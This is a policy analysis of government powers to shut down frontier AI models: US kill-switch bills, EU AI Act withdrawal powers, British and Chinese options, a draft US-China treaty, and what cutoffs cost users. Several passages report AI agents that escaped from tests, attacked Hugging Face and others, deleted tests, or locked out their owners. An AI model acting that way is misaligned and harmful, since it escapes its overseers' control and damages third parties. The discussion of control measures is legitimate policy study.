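The table gives the position in early December 2026.

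| Measure | Who could order a stop | What would justify it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July; not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No new government power to order one | Federal guidelines | Introduced in the House by 21 September; not passed |
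| Frontier Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July; not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Lack of approval, or superintelligence | Unveiled in September; not passed |
| SB 1047, California | The developer, or a court at the state's request | A violation of the law, for a court order | Vetoed in September 2024 |
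| Executive order, California | No general power over private companies | Not applicable | Issued on 18 September |

Feldgoise and colleagues also cite kill-switch legislation from Republican congressman Thomas Kean Jr. and a Senate bill, S. 5417, which may be Kennedy's. The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its session ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

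### How quickly should Congress act?

Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the end of 2026. OpenAI's further incident in September supports his view that the problem is too urgent for a long study. The public seems to agree with his basic idea, since his office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. But voters who want companies to have a working switch may not want a cabinet secretary to control it, so the poll supports the technical duty more than the emergency power.

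By mid-September the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

Congress could separate the duty to build and test shutdown tools from the emergency power. The duty carries little risk of abuse, because the company decides when to use the tools. The emergency power needs more careful drafting, because rushed drafting can cause problems like those in the testing exclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects even to the technical duty. He told Reason that companies might treat the government's requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to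 do better. That can happen when a standard is easy to meet. But OpenAI took nine days to link an attack to its own agents, which suggests that competition had not produced very good safety.

Another objection is that a legal power is useless against a system that has locked out its owners. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers while it attacks air traffic control. Ordering the developer to stop it would achieve nothing, because the developer is already trying to. A developer in that position needs a tested switch. The emergency power matters when a company can stop a system but does not want to, or does not believe that it needs to.

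### Who should judge the danger?

Days before the June letter, Amodei argued in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His refusal to withdraw Fable 5 soon afterwards is consistent with this position, since by Anthropic's account the government had offered only verbal evidence and no such assessment. But it suggests that companies will accept a government power to block models in principle more readily than they will accept any particular order.

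Amodei's proposal and Lieu's bill cover different situations. An assessment before release suits a dispute like the one over Fable 5, in which experts can compare what models do and argue about the results. An emergency order is better when an agent is already attacking someone and there is no time for a full assessment. If a law provided only one of these powers, officials would be tempted to stretch it to cover the other case, as they stretched export law in June.

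Rozenshtein mainly argues that if Washington wants to treat frontier models as security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress must supply meaningful standards and a defined process. The June letter had neither. A statute would give judges a standard for reviewing officials' decisions, though it would not make the officials impartial.

That works only if the standards are clear. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill gives the decision to the Secretary and lists the available measures, though an order could cover anything from one account to a whole model. The bill is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because its definition of a covered incident includes an agent that deletes some tests but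 probably excludes a serious jailbreak.

A vague trigger is more worrying when a political appointee controls it. Thierer expects the government to misuse the power more often than it uses it well. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that governments will take control of frontier AI whatever its defenders say, because the security risks are real. He fears that intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" will end up with that control, and he wants security measures that distribute some of the power. Under Lieu's bill, the Homeland Security Secretary and the two officials the Secretary must consult all serve at the president's pleasure. A president could use the power too freely to punish a company, or might not use it when it was needed if they regarded loss of control as a hoax.

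### A quick order with a short life

The bill could still allow fast action, with less risk of abuse, if emergency orders expired after a few days unless a judge extended them. American surveillance law has a similar rule. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court can examine secret evidence, which would be useful here too, because a public description of a jailbreak or security flaw could help attackers.

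Suppose a shutdown costs $10 million a day, and officials think there is a 20% chance that it will prevent $500 million of damage. The expected benefit is $100 million. An order that lasts 18 days, as the June controls did, costs $180 million and is not worth issuing. If a judge reviews the order after three days and extends it to 18 only when the danger is real, the expected cost falls to $60 million. Officials could then justify acting on weaker evidence, because a mistaken order would cost $30 million instead of $180 million.

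Judges are not experts in AI, and a company's engineers will usually know more than the court or the government. The judge would therefore need an independent technical assessment, perhaps from organisations like those the Frontier Act would license. Three days is too short for a thorough assessment, but long enough to check whether the evidence exists and whether a narrower measure would work. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge the evaluation behind the June order by 15 June.

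## How far does one country's power over a model reach?

The government of the country where a developer is based can usually end access to its model everywhere, because the developer controls the weights wherever the servers are. A government with data centres in its country can shut down the servers there, and one whose country has only users can block the model within its borders. In June 2026 the US government ended access to Fable 5 in every country without needing any other government's consent.

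### One model and three governments

Suppose an American company develops a model, runs it in a data centre in Ireland and sells access to a hospital group in India.

The US government could order the company to stop. The legal basis might be as doubtful as it was in June, but the company would probably obey before challenging the order. Its engineers in California could shut down the Irish servers remotely, without anyone in Ireland agreeing. Similarly, Mondaq says that hosting a model in Britain helps with data protection but does not stop the company from switching the service off remotely.

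The Irish government could make the data centre's operator disconnect the machines, if Irish law gave it grounds. The company could then send the hospital's requests to servers in Virginia, and the doctors might notice only a slight delay. Ireland also has little authority over the model itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of such models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

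The Indian government could ban the service and tell internet carriers to block it, as it did with TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020. That would cut off the hospital, though some Indians would get around the block. It would not affect anyone in other countries. If the US government had already stopped the model, India could not bring it back.

India would be in an even weaker position if an agent running on the model broke into an Indian power company. The agent could attack through machines in other countries, so blocking the developer's service in India would probably not stop it. Indian officials would have to ask the developer or the US government for help. A country that only has users of a model can block their access to it much more easily than it can protect them from attacks that use it.

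Once a model's weights are published, the country whose data centre runs a copy has the most direct power over that copy. If a Chinese developer publishes its weights and an Irish firm runs a copy in Ireland for Indian customers, the Irish government can switch that copy off but the Chinese government can't. Anyone with another copy can still run the model elsewhere.

### What the European Union can do

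A government whose country has no leading AI developer can still influence one that wants to sell in its market. The EU has set out its powers in unusual detail. Its AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, and the Commission's online guide to the Act gives their official text.

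| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include source code, and appoint outside experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
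| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine. A fine on Anthropic in 2027, based on its 2026 revenue, could be at least $1 billion. The maximum emergency fine in Lieu's bill would take about 50 days to add up to that amount.

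The procedure does not suit an emergency, because it would not make an unwilling company stop an agent the same day. Article 93 sets no deadline for a provider to act. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are sensible in a dispute about a model's safeguards.

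It is also unclear how much evidence a withdrawal requires. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the text does not repeat that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A company would argue, with some justification, that the harsher measure can't require less evidence than the milder one.

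The Act regulates supply to the EU market, so a provider could probably satisfy a withdrawal request by blocking European customers and continuing to operate elsewhere. In the Irish example, the Commission probably could not stop the servers near Dublin from answering requests from a hospital in India. Mondaq raises the opposite problem of a model that runs outside the EU but causes harm inside it.

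### Has the Commission withdrawn a model?

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission using these powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office sent the first requests on 29 August. Some concerned security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had filed the required incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents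 had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

Such a case would have to settle whether the Act applies to a model in testing, since the Act has exemptions for research before release. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during a test, but that they do apply if the model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. That reading would close the gap left by Lieu's bill, but a court might find that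 the Act's wording doesn't support it.

The Commission can now demand access to models, whereas in the spring it had to rely on invitations. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that four or five meetings with Anthropic about the first Mythos model had not gained the Commission access, although Britain's AISI had already tested it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. But using its powers could have serious political consequences, because President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

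### Britain's argument about a switch

British ministers have some power over AI exports but no law designed for shutting down a model. The Export Control Act 2002 covers dual-use software and technology, which could include AI. Mondaq points out that the Act is mainly meant to stop transfers abroad and would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology at home.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 might fill part of this gap. When an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security, it lets ministers make regulations that ban activities or allow the state to take property. These regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. The Act does not mention AI, so ministers would have to work out during the emergency how it applied to a data centre.

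Before the June withdrawal, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down an AI system or the data centre hosting it if it posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court.

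According to Mondaq's summary, ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been "compromised". Nobody had taken over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they fit that description less well than a model taken over by hackers would.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in early September. The government, by then led by Andy Burnham, rejected the idea on 11 September. Its main reason, as reported in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026), was that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. It also said that companies were responsible for the safety of their products and that the bill would already strengthen data centre security. It was still considering more targeted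 measures.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the British parliament's decision to reject an AI kill switch understandable, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). He doubts that one country's switch can work without the companies and the rest of the infrastructure. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports another complaint, that a switch leaves British firms dependent on foreign technology. Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal in mid-September.

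The government's reason is a good argument against the idea that Britain could stop an American model worldwide, but a weaker one against Sobel's amendment, which was about machines in Britain. If a customer were using a British data centre to attack hospitals and the operator refused to disconnect it, it would not matter that similar models existed abroad. Britain also has more influence than most countries without an American-style AI industry, because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. DeepMind's American parent could still run those models elsewhere.

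### China's published powers

China's published rules give officials clear powers over AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users in breach of Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration of China can tell other organisations to block it by technical means. This is the same power India has in the earlier example, but China has far more practice in blocking websites.

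For models that Chinese companies offer abroad, the government would have to rely on other laws. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use goods, technology and services, including when Chinese companies supply them to foreigners. China also keeps a list of technologies that cannot be exported without permission, and in 2020 it added some kinds of AI, such as personalised recommendation. In principle, officials could try something like Lutnick's letter, but it is just as uncertain whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

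Many of China's strongest models have open weights, so the government could forbid companies from releasing new models but could not recall those already released.

### A draft treaty between rivals

If no government can stop every dangerous system alone, governments could share the power to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join.

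The treaty would limit the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Kind of training | Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |

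These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the highest limit by mid-2025.

To enforce the limits, countries would have to find their AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and would then update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a cluster just small enough to escape inspection could not quickly train a forbidden model.

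Better algorithms would weaken this protection. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research. Research is harder to inspect than a building full of chips, and restricting it would be much harder to justify to scientists.

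Even people who want limits on training disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set a threshold above which training would be forbidden, and the thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

The treaty would mainly restrict training and let people keep using existing models, so Fable 5 could have stayed on sale and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have run as before. Scher and colleagues accept that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive checks. The events of summer 2026 make that possibility harder to dismiss than it was when they published the draft in November 2025.

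The draft would let the treaty's technical body pause a training run that shows worrying signs, which is the closest it comes to a shared switch. But the United States and China could each veto that body's decisions. On a literal reading, either country could stop a rival's large training run from starting by withholding an inspector's approval, but the rival could veto an order to pause the run once it had started.

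### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have agreed to something much more modest. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

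The US-China AI incident channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other quickly about serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). He also said the two countries expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither description includes an obligation for either country to stop a system.

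Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover different incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a warning when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments will concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified under Triolo's description but might not have under Chan's.

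Triolo also points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. A fast line between Washington and Beijing would have been useless in July until OpenAI realised the attackers were its own agents.

### What would a shared switch need?

Governments would first have to agree on a trigger. Unauthorised access to another organisation's computers is fairly easy to establish, but it would include many minor cases. "Loss of control" better describes the real fear but leaves far more room for argument. A sensible agreement might require a warning for unauthorised access and a shutdown only when an agent keeps attacking or its developer can't contain it.

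Affected countries would also need notice. In June, British organisations lost access to Fable 5 without any notice. If the concern is who might use a model, a few days' notice could let hospitals abroad move to another system, although it would also give a hostile user more time. If an agent is attacking someone, the government should stop it immediately and tell other countries at the same time.

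Proving that the system has stopped is the hardest part. Anyone can check that a public service no longer answers, but a foreign government can't see whether the developer is still running a copy internally or whether an intelligence agency is using one. Even OpenAI, searching its own systems, needed more than a week to shut down every known copy of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors would need access to the developer's records and chips, which hold trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Scher and colleagues admit that their own inspections could leak sensitive information.

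Someone has to decide who may use the kill switch. Suppose the United States and China each recognise 80% of real emergencies, raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, and judge independently.

| Rule | Real emergencies stopped | Harmless systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either country can order a stop | 96% | About 10% |
| Both countries must agree | 64% | 0.25% |

The first rule protects better against an escaped agent, but it lets each country shut down the other's industry, and rivals would sometimes misuse that power on purpose as well as by mistake. The second protects both industries but fails in over a third of real emergencies. A country whose own company was in trouble would also have a reason to delay a shutdown.

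Other countries have a separate objection, which is that neither rule gives them a vote. The draft treaty's governing council would at first include only the United States and China, and countries that refused to join the treaty would lose access to AI chips. India would then depend on two foreign governments instead of one.

A more realistic arrangement would leave each switch with the country that already controls the developer. Each government would promise to use its switch when an agreed trigger occurred, notify the others and let them check the result. This would require less trust than a joint switch, but a government could still break its promise. Even this may be too ambitious for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support.

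## What do cutoffs cost users, and which competitors gain?

The June cutoff did little harm to most users, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working, though security teams stood to lose more. Payment records from American businesses show no clear move to rival companies or Chinese models in those weeks. But foreign governments now have a concrete reason to doubt that their access to American models will last.

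### What users lost in June

According to R Street, customers had no warning, and both models were off worldwide by midnight on 12 June. Anthropic apologised that evening but gave no date for their return. It said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though few of them can have come to depend on it in three days.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the withdrawal's effect on the market, reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct loss to be limited because companies had not had time to build the model deeply into their systems. Legion LegalTech, which sued the government, was an exception. Most other customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a week earlier.

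Sales after Fable 5's return give a rough idea of the money at stake. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* uses spending data from the corporate card company's customers. In its first month back, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens (the units of text providers charge for) that these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $129 million a day in May. If Fable 5 had brought in 11.4% of that, 18 days offline would have put about $260 million of sales at risk. Anthropic would have kept part of this, because customers could buy Opus instead.

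A cutoff would do far more damage to customers who had used a model for a year than to new ones. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read 2,000 claims a day, and a trained employee can read 40. Replacing the model would take 50 employees. If the insurer has kept only ten after a year, they can read 400 claims a day, and someone has to decide which 400 are most urgent.

### What a business needs to survive a cutoff

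A business first has to know where it uses AI. In TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, the chief executive of the security company ThreatAware recommends an inventory that records, for every AI tool, where the model is located, what data it can reach, who has access to it, and how a change in vendor policy, regulation or export controls would affect the work that depends on it. His company sells security products, but the last item is useful, and an ordinary software inventory might leave it out.

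The business also needs a second model that it has already tested, because equally capable models can behave differently. If a lender's software expects the answer "approve", "refer" or "decline", a model that adds a sentence of explanation could break it. The lender could run a few hundred old applications through both models, compare the results, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. It would also need a manual fallback for decisions that cannot wait.

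A second American model may not be enough to protect a firm from a cutoff. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 vetted organisations for its first 13 days, until 9 July, according to AI Central's *The Undercut*. In the last days of June, ordinary customers could therefore use neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's, although older models from both companies still worked. An open-weight model on the firm's own computers would give better protection, since nobody can withdraw the copy, but the firm would need suitable hardware and people who can run it.

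Small firms find this harder because much of the work is the same whatever a firm's size. If testing a second model takes 80 working days a year, a firm with five engineers spends about 7% of its engineers' time on it, while a firm with 500 spends less than 0.1%.

Many firms have only one main supplier. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, by the payments company Slash, analyses card payments by its customers. Among software companies and startups with meaningful spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, only 15.4% used both in July, down from 26.8% in June. These figures do not show that the June cutoff led companies to keep two suppliers.

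Heavy AI users are better prepared for a cutoff. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* covers businesses that use model-serving platforms, which give access to many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June, 93.2% of these businesses were also Anthropic customers and 85.8% were OpenAI customers. 3.6% bought from neither company, so about 83% bought from both. Businesses using these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the median business that buys AI.

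### The cost to defenders

Security teams had started to rely on Mythos before the cutoff. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that in a single release, the Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs the model had found. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities across 281 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%.

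Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is people who can sort and fix the flaws. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Mozilla has paid staff for this, but many of the projects that received Anthropic's reports probably don't.

If maintainers already had a backlog of about 1,500 known flaws to repair, they lost little when the cutoff kept them from learning of more for 18 days. But Fable 5 could also write repairs, as Amazon's researchers had asked it to do, and teams that used it this way lost help where capacity was scarcest. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so some teams may have been able to fall back on Mythos Preview if the company was still offering it.

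CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the controls hindered defenders without deterring attackers. The government would reply that the same backlog of unrepaired flaws shows why the ability is dangerous, since an attacker may need only one of them while a defender has to repair every serious one. An official had told Axios that the government needed time to harden its own systems, and Krikorian himself accepts that the threat is real and that a control can gain some time.

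Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws a month in a widely used program, and the program's maintainers can repair 20. If everyone has the model, attackers may learn of the 80 flaws that are still open. If nobody has it, the maintainers lose the 20 repairs, but the model doesn't expose the other 80 flaws to attackers. If only the maintainers have it, they can make the repairs without helping attackers much. This favours vetted access over general release or a full shutdown, provided the maintainers are included. The government's list of 26 June covered only American organisations, so it did not help a volunteer in Poland who maintains a program that American banks use.

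The argument for keeping the model from attackers also depends on what other models they can use. Krikorian cites AISI tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview completed it in three. On that evidence, withdrawing Anthropic's models removed only part of the danger, though Mythos 5 may have been further ahead of GPT-5.5 than the preview was.

### How close are the open-weight substitutes?

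Two Chinese companies released strong open-weight models around the time of the order. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code that week, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 within days. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. Z.ai may have timed and advertised the release that way, but developing such a model usually takes months, so the work must have begun long before 12 June.

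AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with closed models. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it is based on fewer tests.

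Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into an index of general ability. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites a May estimate from CAISI, the American government's testing unit. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier frontier models.

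| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open-weight and closed models, on average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics | About 8 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier closed models | 93 days |
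| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo with earlier closed models | 177 days |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities and different sets of models. A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together and found that it was the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks but still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

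An ordinary customer who lost Fable 5 in June could still buy Opus 4.8, which was newer than the models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests, so GLM-5.2 was not the obvious replacement. GLM-5.2 was more attractive to a customer who feared losing every American model, because it would keep working whatever the US government did.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A shutdown that also cuts off defenders shortens that time. Approved American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days, about 7% to 12% of a lag of four to seven months, and some others waited longer.

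### Did customers switch to Chinese models?

The most detailed record of these weeks comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* gives each vendor's share of its weekly traffic. The last column combines the shares of four Chinese companies.

| Week | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi |
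|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

The figures only weakly support the analysis's conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers. The analysis measures Anthropic's loss from the week Fable 5 came out. Measured from the week before, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and its traffic grew by roughly a fifth because the whole marketplace was growing. The five Chinese companies' combined share was 66.8% at the start of the month and 65.8% at the end, so GLM seems to have gained mostly from other Chinese models, although the table leaves out smaller vendors, whose combined share rose from almost nothing to about 5%.

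The daily figures also suggest that customers were responding to a new product. In the three days after the order, traffic to the older GLM-5.1 stayed below its usual level of about 63 billion tokens a day. It jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. If the cutoff alone had driven developers to GLM, the rise should have started earlier.

American companies' shift to Chinese models began months before the cutoff, though AI Central claims that use surged during it. Chinese models had carried more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11% in 2025, according to CNBC data reported by The Decoder. That share is lower than the one in the table, presumably because traffic was measured differently. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the change saves millions of dollars.

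Price also seems to explain what happened later. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. The average price per token there fell by 23.2% that month. In AISI's tests, one long cyber run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Savings can be smaller than the difference in price per token, because some models use many more tokens for the same job. *Quantitative Analysis* puts GLM-5.2 at about 42,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 at about 16,000.

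Developers who use these marketplaces are unusually willing to change models. Ramp's records, which cover a broader range of businesses, show a much smaller shift. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for model-serving platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month. It reached 6.1% in July, so the cutoff did not noticeably speed up the trend. Ramp also found that businesses buying AI for the first time still chose American companies.

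These records mostly describe American customers, who lost Fable 5 by accident. Foreign companies that the order deliberately excluded had a stronger reason to leave and might behave differently.

### National plans and national money

Governments outside the United States reacted strongly. Canada's government lost access to Mythos days after receiving it in June. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Cohere competes with Anthropic and could gain from any Canadian effort to buy from domestic companies.

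Graylin and Rosenwasser point to existing systems built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The systems include Singapore's national model, K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates, and a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published just after the order. These governments have reduced their dependence on American companies, but they did most of the work before June. They still depend on Alibaba for future versions, although it cannot take back the weights they hold.

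The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier ability without the risk of export controls. *Quantitative Analysis* describes Fugu as a small model that coordinates other models. If some of those are American hosted models, an order like the one in June could still disrupt Fugu.

TechRadar claims that several governments sped up investment in their own AI after the cutoff, but it names no governments and gives no sums. Singapore's choice of Qwen and Canada's alarm do not show that anyone spent more because of the order. Better evidence would be a new budget line, a data-centre contract or a cancelled American contract that officials linked to the order. Public budgets take months to change, so the lack of such evidence by December does not prove that the order had no effect.

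### Competition among American companies

OpenAI does not seem to have gained many business customers while Fable 5 was off. In June, the share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell to 39.5%. Anthropic's share rose again in July, to 43.5%. A business counts as a customer even if it buys very little, so these figures could miss large accounts that moved some of their work elsewhere.

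Slash's data are weak evidence that customers left because of the cutoff. Anthropic received 47.6% of Slash customers' spending on AI platforms in June, slightly less than OpenAI's 49.9%, and 67.9% in July. But total AI spending in the data fell by about 39% from May to June and then doubled in July, and Slash warns that a few large bills can move the results.

OpenAI's clearer gains came after Fable 5 had returned. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter, to over $40 billion, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that Fable 5 attracted less business than expected. Ramp blames the model's price, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

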